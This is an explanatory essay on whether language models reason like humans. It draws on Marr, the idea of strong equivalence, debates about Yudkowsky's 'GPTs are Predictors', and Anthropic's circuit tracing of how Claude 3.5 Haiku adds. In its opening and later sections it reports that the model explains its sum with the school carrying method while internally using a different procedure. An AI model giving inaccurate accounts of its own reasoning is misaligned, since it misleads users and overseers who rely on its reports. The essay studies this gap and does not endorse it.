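# Human-like language model outputs produced by inhuman internal computation

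## What it means for a language model to be like a human

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, it answers 95. If the user asks how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model instead estimates the total roughly and calculates its last digit exactly, in parallel.

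People mostly judge language models by their text. When that text reads like a person's reasoning, it can lead them to conclude that something like a person's reasoning produced it. Some writers on AI say that the people a model imitates are "human-level". Whether those writers are right depends first on what a language model does, and then on what "human-level" means.

### Predicting the next token

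A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its basic task is to predict text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words, short numbers or punctuation marks. The network takes the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", it assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and a little to words such as "a" or "one". To write, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so each new token takes one run.

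Each run of the network is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers, which in the models that Lindsey and colleagues study are of two kinds: attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position. After the last layer, the network turns the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Since the number of layers is fixed, any calculation that the next token requires must fit into a fixed number of steps. The model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text, where later passes can use them. Researchers call this written-out reasoning a chain of thought, and a model that answers "95" straight away has done the sum without one.

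Training sets the values of the parameters. In pretraining, the network receives an enormous amount of text, and at each position the training program computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this a vast number of times. The network learns whatever procedures lower the loss, and nobody writes in a procedure for addition, for example. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

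Developers then use post-training to turn the network, which will continue any text, into a chat assistant. They train it further on sample conversations and also use reinforcement learning, in which human raters or automatic checks score its outputs and the training program makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### The model and the characters it plays

Millions of people wrote the text on the internet, so a network that predicts it well has to continue a cross-examination as a barrister would and a homework question as a confused fourteen-year-old would. Since 2022, many people who write about AI safety have called such a network a "simulator" and the characters who speak in its output, real or invented, "simulacra". The helpful assistant in a chat window is one of these characters, and post-training has made it the default.

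The network is usually compared to the laws of physics, and the characters it produces to people governed by those laws. One student can fail a chemistry exam and another pass it under the same physical laws, so we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from one character is weak evidence about the network, which may well produce the right answer if the preceding text introduces an expert. The comparison is imperfect because the network's parameters store the knowledge used to produce its characters, whereas the laws of physics don't store any knowledge of chemistry.

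The abilities of a network can therefore differ from those of a character it plays, usually because the network can do more. To predict a beginner's chess game well, a network must predict the blunders, even if it can also predict a master's moves. But it cannot play a character who reliably succeeds at something the network's own computation cannot achieve. It helps to call the network "the predictor" when distinguishing it from its characters. This description fits pretrained networks best. Reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not they resemble human writing, so a post-trained network is no longer purely a predictor, and people disagree about how much of the simulator description still applies.

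In the 36 + 59 example, the assistant talks about carrying the 1, as a person who had just done the sum might. The predictor makes the estimate and calculates the last digit.

### Three readings of "human-level"

Calling a simulated character human-level may mean that a reader could not tell its output from a person's. It may also mean that the character can do roughly what some person can do, no more and no less, or that it gets from question to answer by steps like those a person would take. People conflate these meanings in conversation because the three properties usually occur together in humans.

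A machine can resemble a human in its outputs, its abilities or its internal process, and one resemblance doesn't guarantee the others. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both give 42 as the sum of 28 and 14, and the answer doesn't show which of them produced it. The calculator can also add eight-digit numbers instantly and without mistakes, which the child can't, but their processes may be quite close. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision, notes that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal digits, and that a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register. General-purpose computers, he adds, mostly convert the numbers to binary first. If a programmer made such a computer wait ten seconds before each answer, refuse sums of more than three digits and make occasional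 mistakes, its answers and ability would resemble a child's, but it would still add in binary.

Even a simple program can produce output that looks human. Dawson (2013), in the cognitive science textbook *Mind Body World*, describes two early programs that held typed conversations. ELIZA, from 1966, picked fragments out of the user's sentences and put them into templates, and some users were hard to convince that it was not a person. PARRY, a few years later, imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Dawson concludes that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, is in some respects too easy to pass. Today's models can do far more than ELIZA, so their fluency is better evidence of ability than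 ELIZA's was, but it is still poor evidence of how they produce their text.

### The same answer by different routes

Marr proposed that understanding a machine that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The sum 28 + 14 illustrates each level.

At the level of *computational theory*, the description covers what the machine computes and why. In this example, the machine maps the pair (28, 14) to 42, and the description includes the general properties of addition, such as that the order of the numbers makes no difference. According to Marr, a cash register adds because only addition meets all of shoppers' ordinary expectations. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should stay the same if the goods are put on the counter in a different order, or split into two piles and paid for separately.

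At the level of *representation and algorithm*, the description specifies how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it takes. To add 28 and 14 in decimal, the school method adds 8 and 4 to get 12, writes 2, carries 1, and adds 2 + 1 + 1 to get 4. In binary, the same sum is 11100 + 1110 = 101010, with a carry out of three columns. A person adding mentally might first add 20 and 10 to get 30, then add 8 and 4 to get 12, and combine them to get 42. All three methods give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ.

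*Hardware implementation* is the level of nerve cells in the child and transistors in the register. In Marr's most vivid example, two engineers used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that never loses at noughts and crosses. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so we can't infer from the silicon chips a language model runs on whether it carries the 1 when it adds.

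Philosophers and psychologists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure to produce them. The terms are usually associated with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's work in the 1980s, but Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1974) had already used them in a title, *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. Definitions of strong equivalence vary a little. Dawson requires the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations available to the algorithm. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, requires a one-to-one match between the intermediate states of the two procedures, with the same transitions between them.

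Buller borrows a small example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One rule that fits is

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*.

The rule (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n* gives *n* for every input from 1 to 5, because one of the brackets is zero, but it gives 126 for 6, because the product is then 120. A second rule replaces the final + *n* with + (2*n* − *n*). The two rules agree on every input, so they are weakly equivalent, but a machine following the second passes through states that a machine following the first never enters. Flanagan was willing to accept both rules as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of what happens in the machine, and that only one of them can be true of it. Buller is surely right when the question is about process. An observer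 who had tried only the numbers 1 to 5 would have concluded that the machine returns its input unchanged, so agreement on a test establishes weak equivalence only for the inputs tested.

If a machine can compute a function, it can do so with indefinitely many algorithms. Buller therefore argues that evidence for one algorithm over another has to bear on the states between input and output. With people, that evidence is indirect, and Dawson sorts it into three kinds.

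The most direct evidence that a model solves a problem as a human does comes from the intermediate states each passes through. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI and cognitive psychology, asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles. One participant had to work out which digit each letter stands for in DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, given that D is 5. The participant spoke 2,186 words in twenty minutes, which Newell and Simon used to chart 238 states of knowledge. A program of 14 rules then reproduced 75 to 80 per cent of the chart. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, values the method but warns that participants leave steps out and may rationalise their steps afterwards.

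Relative difficulty is another source of evidence. If two systems use the same procedure, the problems that take one of them longer should also take the other longer. Errors are a third source. Marr notes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and Pylyshyn describes research that reconstructed children's subtraction procedures in detail from their wrong answers alone. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever number it belongs to, will write 52 − 17 = 45 and 63 − 28 = 45. The repeated pattern suggests a faulty procedure rather than carelessness.

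Even with good evidence, whether two procedures count as the same depends on how finely we divide them into steps. The child and the cash register both "add the column and carry", but in more detail, the child may remember that 8 + 4 is 12 or count up on fingers, while the register does neither. Pylyshyn wants to describe procedures down to steps that contain no further reasoning, but concedes that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying those steps. Any claim that two procedures are or aren't strongly equivalent is therefore about a particular level of detail.

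### Features, circuits and interventions

Unlike Newell and Simon, researchers studying a language model can record every number in every forward pass, but these numbers are hard to interpret. A single artificial neuron, the obvious unit to examine, often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say this is likely because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so has to spread each concept across many of them.

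Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that they can link to a describable property, such as "this is about Texas" or "the sum ends in 5". A circuit is a set of connected components, often features, that together carry out a task. Ameisen and colleagues look for both by training a second network, a replacement model, to reproduce what the original's MLP layers do, with only a few of its units active at any moment. They can then graph which features affect which others as the model produces a given token.

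Such a graph is a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues show how to test one with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features as an intermediate step. Observing the "Texas" activity is not enough to show that the model uses it to reach "Austin", because the network might represent Texas as one of many things that go with Dallas and still get "Austin" from a memorised link between the two cities.

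An intervention can test whether the intermediate step contributes to the answer, because it changes the model's internal activity and leaves the prompt alone. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's output changed to "Sacramento", which should not have happened if the answer depended only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model then produced the capitals of other states. The intermediate step therefore contributes to the answer, but so do shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues also found.

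A successful intervention is good evidence that a mechanism exists and matters on that prompt, but much weaker evidence that no other mechanism is involved. On a varied set of prompts, with the easy predictions left out, the best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer test model half the time. For any single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the two models' outputs match, but nobody can interpret those terms, and the graphs don't show why attention layers move the information they do. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample.

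### Inhuman compared with whom?

"Inhuman" describes how a model's procedure relates to a human one, so facts about the model alone cannot establish it. The human side is easy to get wrong, because people's own procedures are often not what one would guess. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, so they seemed to be scanning it in memory. The digit's position in the list made no difference to the time, which suggests that people scanned to the end even after finding a match, although it would be more sensible to stop there. A researcher who found this procedure in a neural network might well have taken it for alien computation.

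Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have, but they are careful to say that the rest of its strategy differs from the "standard algorithms for addition used by humans". Schools teach those algorithms for use on paper, so they are poor evidence of how people add 36 and 59 in their heads.

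## Arguments made without looking inside the model

Philosophers argued long before today's language models that a conversation cannot reveal the process behind it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

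Block's machine gives replies as sensible as its programmers could make them, yet it never works anything out. Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and used it to attack the view that being intelligent simply means being able to respond sensibly. A weaker conclusion is enough for language models, that even an hour of sensible conversation doesn't establish what kind of process produced it.

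The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's table of conversations. Even if only two words made sense at each point in a 1,000-word conversation, the table would have to store 2^1000 conversations, or about 10^301, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the argument concerns what intelligence is. That is a fair philosophical answer, but the size of the table matters a great deal for actual machines. Even a network with trillions of parameters can store only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, yet it replies sensibly to prompts that nobody has typed before. It must therefore produce most of its replies by some more compact procedure, which may or may not resemble a person's.

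### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

We know how language models are trained, so we can also ask what sort of process that training is likely to produce. The best-known attempt to answer this is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post argues against a common belief that a network trained on human text can't become smarter than the humans who wrote it.

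Yudkowsky's main counterexample is a list, which probably exists somewhere online, of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the entry "8633, 89, 97" could pick the two primes and multiply them, but a network that has read only "8633" has to factor it to predict "89". If each prime had three hundred digits, a computer could still multiply them instantly, but no publicly known method could factor the product in practice. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPTs to manage this. The example shows only that a predictor may need more ability than the writer had, and that training would keep rewarding improvement beyond the writer's level.

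Some ordinary text is like this too. A journalist reports an election after it has happened, and a scientist writes the results section after running the experiment, but a network has to predict both from the preceding text. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same point with doctors' case histories, where the doctor may already know how the patient fared but the network has only the earlier part of the write-up.

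A forum user called titotal objected in the replies to Yudkowsky that prediction looks like a poor route to superhuman chess. A network trained on human games would model how a champion like Magnus Carlsen plays, and it would lose badly to a chess engine built to win. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the game records name the winner first, a user can write "white wins" at the top, and a good enough predictor should then give White very strong moves. titotal conceded that such a system might beat the best human, but maintained that it would still be matching patterns in human games, and far less efficiently than an engine. Both points seem right to me if we treat them as separate claims, that prediction doesn't limit a system to human ability and that it can be a slow way to exceed it.

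The hash example in Yudkowsky's post shows that predicting a text is different from producing a plausible one. A hash function turns any text into a string of random-looking characters that nobody can practically turn back into the text. In a list that gives each hash before its text, a person can write a convincing entry by choosing a phrase first and then computing its hash. A network might in principle do the same internally, but a commenter in the LessWrong thread on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that training would select against it.

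The pretraining loss explains why. Suppose that the hash uses 16 different characters, all equally likely. A network that gives each a probability of 1/16 has a loss of about 2.8 on the first character. Another network selects a phrase first, then puts 90 per cent on the first character of its hash and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15. That character is correct one time in sixteen, and the network's average loss is about 4.7. Training therefore favours the even spread, and the resulting network writes a meaningless hash followed by an unrelated phrase, which no competent author of such a list would do. This is an extreme case, but it shows that training favours accurate probabilities even where they make the character incoherent.

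Yudkowsky also considers human error. An actress who knows you well enough can predict your mistakes and reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a predictor playing a weak character isn't necessarily as error-prone as that character. But the character's mistakes don't show that the predictor can do better, since an actress who gets a sum wrong in character may also be bad at sums.

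The critics in the thread mostly accepted that prediction is not limited to human ability. Models may have passed people years ago on the training task itself. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes games in which people tried the task. Critics objected that an unfamiliar guessing game may understate how well a reader's brain predicts text without effort. On LessWrong, in *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu and habryka discussed whether a network would have to reach human-level ability internally before its output could match a person's. habryka expected it to develop many "vastly superhuman" capabilities, such as a far larger memory for facts. These claims are all about ability, and a system more capable than a person could still use a person's methods.

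### From a harder task to an inhuman process

The last step of Yudkowsky's argument does concern methods. He says that predicting internet text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans. This step drew most of the criticism.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison of difficulty. He argued that brains predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. His example was a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, and whose brain therefore had to model the results of vast numbers of particle collisions. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that human ability isn't enough to solve the GPT's task. That is true, but it is also true of many other tasks. As one reply in the LessWrong thread noted, a phone can store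 a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but that is little evidence of how the two compare overall.

The difficulty of a task also reveals little about a system that performs it badly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this with a game of rock paper scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A player who ignores the encrypted move and picks at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained system wins a third of its games, the difficulty of perfect play is no evidence that the system does anything clever.

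The argument about process therefore depends mostly on "different" rather than "harder", as Kulveit observed in a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Kulveit agreed that the two tasks differ in what the system has to predict, and added that brains and networks differ in architecture and resources. Both have limited computation for each prediction. According to Kulveit, these limits can lead a network to think as a human would, or to predict human output in a highly non-human way.

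Errors show how limited resources can favour a human-like process. Kulveit divides them into systematic and random ones. The child in the subtraction research makes a systematic error by always taking the smaller digit from the larger, and so writes 52 − 17 = 45. The easiest way to predict this child's next answer is probably to run the same faulty procedure. If the child instead wrote 53 by a slip of the pencil, a predictor could not have foreseen it with any feasible amount of modelling, and a sensible one would just leave a little probability for slips.

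By contrast, the network's fixed depth can favour inhuman procedures. Yudkowsky notes that people spend hours or days on some of the text that GPT-4 has to predict, while the network has perhaps 200 serial steps for each token. A person can work out a long sum on scrap paper and include only the answer in the text, but the network has to produce the first token of that answer in a single forward pass. If the person's method needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers, the network can't copy it within that pass. It has to guess or use a method with fewer consecutive steps, perhaps by doing more of the work in parallel. Yudkowsky's "surprising" is therefore too strong as a general claim, because the same training task can favour human procedures for some problems and inhuman ones for others.

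### Predicting a person's reasoning to get an answer

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that GPTs are best thought of as predictors, that they should be expected to think very differently from humans, and that they would become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict a person's words or does that thinking by predicting them, which the loss function doesn't determine.

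Christiano's test case is a news story whose outcome the model has to predict. Suppose the story is about a port strike. One prompt stops just before the result of the union's vote, and the model continues from there. A second prompt introduces an analyst who thinks step by step about how the vote will go, and the model writes the analyst's reasoning before giving a result. The analyst might note that members rejected the last two offers, but that the strike fund is running low and the new offer is higher, and conclude that they will accept it.

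If the first prompt gives better forecasts, the model has knowledge that helps it predict the story but doesn't appear in the analyst's reasoning. If the second does better, some of the model's ability depends on copying human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when a person takes them. Christiano thought each prompt would do better in some ways. The model has absorbed tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but imitating human reasoning seemed the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

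Writing out the analyst's reasoning gives the model many more forward passes, so the second prompt might do better because of the extra computation rather than because the steps are human ones. A fairer test would have the model write the same number of tokens without useful reasoning, or would change one of the analyst's steps and check whether the forecast changed to match.

Even if the second prompt clearly won, that would show a human-like process only at the level of the written steps. The network still produces each word of "the strike fund is running low" in a forward pass, possibly in a way that no analyst would recognise. As with any claim of strong equivalence, whether the process is human-like depends on the level of detail. Christiano also expected the human steps to matter less as models improved. A sufficiently powerful predictor would use them only for a little extra computation,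 though he thought AI would transform the world well before that point.

### What shared mistakes can show

In *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, published a month after Yudkowsky's post, the LessWrong user Max H (2023) defends the more modest principle that a system can predict a process well without working similarly. Max H restricts the claim to how a model predicts the next token or next few tokens, and excludes longer reasoning.

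Max H imagines a language model that aliens have trained on their own internet. It could think like the aliens, or it could predict their text using much the same mechanisms as our models use to predict ours. If the latter is true, the mechanisms depend more on the network and its training than on the minds that wrote the text. Max H leaves the answer open, and allows that human brains, alien brains and both kinds of model might be similar in some important sense. The thought experiment therefore can't show that models are inhuman, but it does show that we can't conclude a model thinks like a human just because humans wrote its training text.

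Another argument concerns a model trained only on the logs that computer programs produce. Given the first lines of a log, a person might work out what program wrote it and then run that program mentally or on a computer. Max H thinks the model is more likely to have memorised many kinds of log and to fill in the new one by analogy. Even a person who runs the program mentally works differently from the computer, though both can reach the same output. To follow a few lines of Python code, we keep track of what each variable stands for, while the computer executes long sequences of machine instructions.

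Max H then tries some short Python sessions on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. In one, the user sets *a* to 3, asks for its value, gets 4, then asks again. No continuation is obviously right, since either the session is fake or something is broken. A person might well give a similar answer, but Max H argues that they would probably reach it by very different mechanisms. Similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar thinking, because there are many ways to be wrong.

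When there are many ways to get a problem wrong, two systems that independently make the same unusual mistake are more likely to share a procedure. This is why psychologists learn so much from children's subtraction errors. But language models are not independent of us. Their training text contains our mistakes, and pretraining rewards a network for reproducing them by whatever means. A shared mistake is much better evidence of a shared procedure when the problem has no close precedent in the training text.

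The commenter faul_sname, whose earlier remark had inspired the Python examples, replied to Max H that the post compares the model with the wrong human. Asking someone for a probability distribution makes them stop and build an explicit model. A single prediction by a language model is more like a snap judgement, so the right comparison is with many experienced Python programmers who each immediately say what comes next. On this view, GPT-4 plays chess like a slightly drunk grandmaster in a blindfold speed game, rather than like a novice trying hard.

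This objection is a good one, and it narrows the disagreement. Max H compared one forward pass with a person who has time to think and do research, and conceded in the discussion that this was slightly unfair. Those two processes are almost certain to differ. It is a much more open question whether a forward pass resembles human intuition, and another reader cited studies on this that compare models with brain recordings.

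### What the name "next-token predictor" leaves out

All these arguments assume a network trained only to predict text. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument, Kelsey Piper gives a small network like this a fragment asking who was president in 1880. The network continues with invented facts in the style of a political history textbook, a kind of text that might contain the fragment. Today's assistants answer the question because their developers have trained them further.

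McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that reinforcement learning also changes the source of the training text. The model learns from its own attempts at a task, and successful attempts become more likely even if no person has ever written anything like them. Yudkowsky's argument was about predicting people, so it doesn't cover this stage of training. A reviewer on LessWrong called the question of a purely predictive GPT "academic in 2024".

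Reinforcement learning could make a model's process more or less human-like. It favors human-like steps only if they work, but it starts from a network that has already learned to produce them, and they often work. We can't tell from the training method alone which effect is larger.

Some people argue that models don't really think at all because they are next-token predictors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor doesn't count against its cognition without further justification. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He cites the theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain also learns by predicting what its senses will deliver next and adjusting itself when it is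 wrong. If prediction shaped both systems, the word "predictor" can't be what separates them. Kulveit had drawn a similar parallel in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, but noted that language models lacked a tight feedback loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. A shared learning principle is still weak evidence that brains and models use the same procedures, because learning by prediction can produce many different procedures.

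People have also used arguments from the training task to make confident forecasts that turned out wrong. One commenter in the LessWrong thread presented an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that errors must build up as a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that all *n* tokens are correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a text of 10,000 tokens would be entirely correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The commenter concluded that any book-length output would be gibberish. Models now write coherent text at that length. The formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected, but a model can correct an earlier mistake as it continues writing.

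### Questions that need experiments

Max H and faul_sname disagreed about what evidence could settle their dispute. faul_sname proposed training a person and an untrained network on the same unfamiliar stream of data, which the person would hear as sound and the network would receive as tokens. The test would be whether the same parts of a new stretch surprised them both. This would avoid the problem of human mistakes in the training text. Max H thought such experiments could be informative, but doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing unless someone also investigated the mechanisms that produced them.

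faul_sname also named a result that would count against the snap-judgement view: a model that could debug a complex, unfamiliar system by building its own detailed model of how the system works, without outside tools. Models today do debug unfamiliar software, but they usually write out long reasoning and run the code as they go. Their success therefore doesn't show what happens within a forward pass.

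In the LessWrong thread, one of Yudkowsky's critics expected GPT-4 to contain a mixture of methods, some found independently because they help to predict text and others picked up from human writing that reflects them. If so, researchers have to examine each task separately. Addition is a convenient first task because textbooks and websites repeatedly explain the school method, giving a network ample opportunity to learn it from people, but other methods also produce the right answer.

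## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Addition is also convenient because researchers can check every case. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all of them, in prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". They traced how the model gets 95. Lindsey and colleagues, from the same team at Anthropic, then looked for the same features in other kinds of text.

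Claude 3.5 Haiku produces "95" as a single token, so it must compute both digits by the end of one forward pass. It doesn't appear to use the school method of finding the 5 first, then the carry, then the 9, though a network with enough layers could do so within that pass.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and how strongly, as the model produced one particular token. The features belong to a replacement model, which stands in for the original model's MLP layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features. A penalty for using many features at once kept the average number active at each token to about 235. Researchers read texts in which a feature is active to work out what it responds to, then label it by hand.

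To draw the graph for a prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and hold its attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine how much information each position takes from each earlier token. The researchers also fix the factors by which the network rescales its internal numbers. Each feature then contributes its activity multiplied by a fixed weight to other features, so a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. A feature becomes active if the contributions reaching it add up to more than a threshold. The correction terms that make the two models' outputs match appear in the graph as "error nodes".

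Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program removes the parts that matter least to the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand, so the diagrams in their papers simplify graphs that are already incomplete.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

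For addition, the researchers plotted each feature's activity on a square grid, which was more informative than reading sample texts. The first number runs along one side of the grid and the second along the other. A feature for sums ending in 5 shows up as diagonal stripes, because pairs with the same sum, such as 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, lie on the same diagonal. A feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 shows up as regularly spaced dots.

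In the graph for 36 + 59, one path uses the approximate size of the numbers. Features for "add something near 57" feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for "the sum is near 92". These labels are approximate, which is why 36 and 60 don't sum to 92.

Another path deals only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit then combine in features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs 95. The fuller graph by Ameisen and colleagues has a third path, which estimates the sum more closely than the rough path. Lindsey and colleagues found the same kinds of features when they asked for the sum in an ordinary chat, although Claude then wrote that it had carried the 1.

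The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a lookup table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such an intermediate step. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect sums ending in 5 directly from the two last digits. It would have to be active for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. But its input is just a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second, so

input(6, 9) + input(7, 8) = input(6, 8) + input(7, 9),

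because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. The network can avoid this by using one set of features to recognise particular pairs of digits and another to collect all the pairs that give a 5.

### Why the model needs no carry

An estimate and a last digit are enough to determine the sum, though neither paper spells out why. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. No separate step for the carry is needed, because the estimate already rules out 85.

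The estimate has to be narrow enough to leave only one number with the right last digit. If it were based only on adding a number in the thirties to one in the fifties, the sum could be anything from 30 + 50 = 80 to 39 + 59 = 98. That range covers 19 numbers, including both 85 and 95, which have the same last digit. Any estimate that spans more than ten numbers can leave two candidates in this way.

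If the model makes a single estimate of the sum and picks the closest number ending in 5, an estimate of 92 gives 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. An estimate of 89 would give 85. This method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If it fails even though the last digit is right, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten, or by a larger multiple of ten if the estimate is very poor.

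A child who forgets to carry the 1 also writes 36 + 59 = 85, so we can't identify the method from one such mistake, but we could from a larger set. Forgetting a carry always makes the answer too low, and it can happen only when there is something to carry. A poor estimate could just as well give 105, and it could also turn 31 + 24, which has no carry, into 45 or 65.

### Interfering with the calculation

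Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path shut down, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which combines the last digit of 9 + 9 with the tens digit of the original answer. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number instead weakened the estimate and left the last-digit path alone.

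This is good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately, but some details don't fit. If suppressing the 6 makes the model add 9 to itself, suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92. It answered 91, though the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. The 98 is also slightly odd, because 88 is closer to the model's rough estimate of 92. The other features for size, including the closer estimate, presumably pushed the answer into the nineties.

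Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. A range that narrow contains at most one number with any given last digit, so the model's remaining information about size seems precise enough for the method to work on this sum. Suppressing the later features for sums ending in 95 spread the answer more widely.

Each graph covers only one sum, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections among all the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems. They found the same general structure, in which features for particular numbers feed lookup features, and these feed features for the sum. Many lookup features also affect the output directly. The "6 plus 9" feature, for example, raises the probability of every output that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. The researchers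 conclude that the model combines several heuristics, each of which narrows down the answer, rather than following a single step-by-step procedure.

### Addition in other kinds of text

Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active even in text that contains no written sum. One example is a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, in which each row gives a start and an end time. Earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicts it will end at minute 45. In another table, a column of costs rises by about $9,000 a month, and the feature is active where the next cost after $26,880 is $35,820.

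One surprising example is an academic citation, "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995". The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. To predict the year, the model uses the same "6 plus 9" feature, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and in years ending in 0. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

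The circuit can also supply an intermediate result that shouldn't appear in the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But together with other features that detect a further step in the expression, they also activate a part of the circuit that multiplies 9 by 3. The researchers suggest that this may be a general way for the model to use one calculation for several purposes, though they show it only for this prompt.

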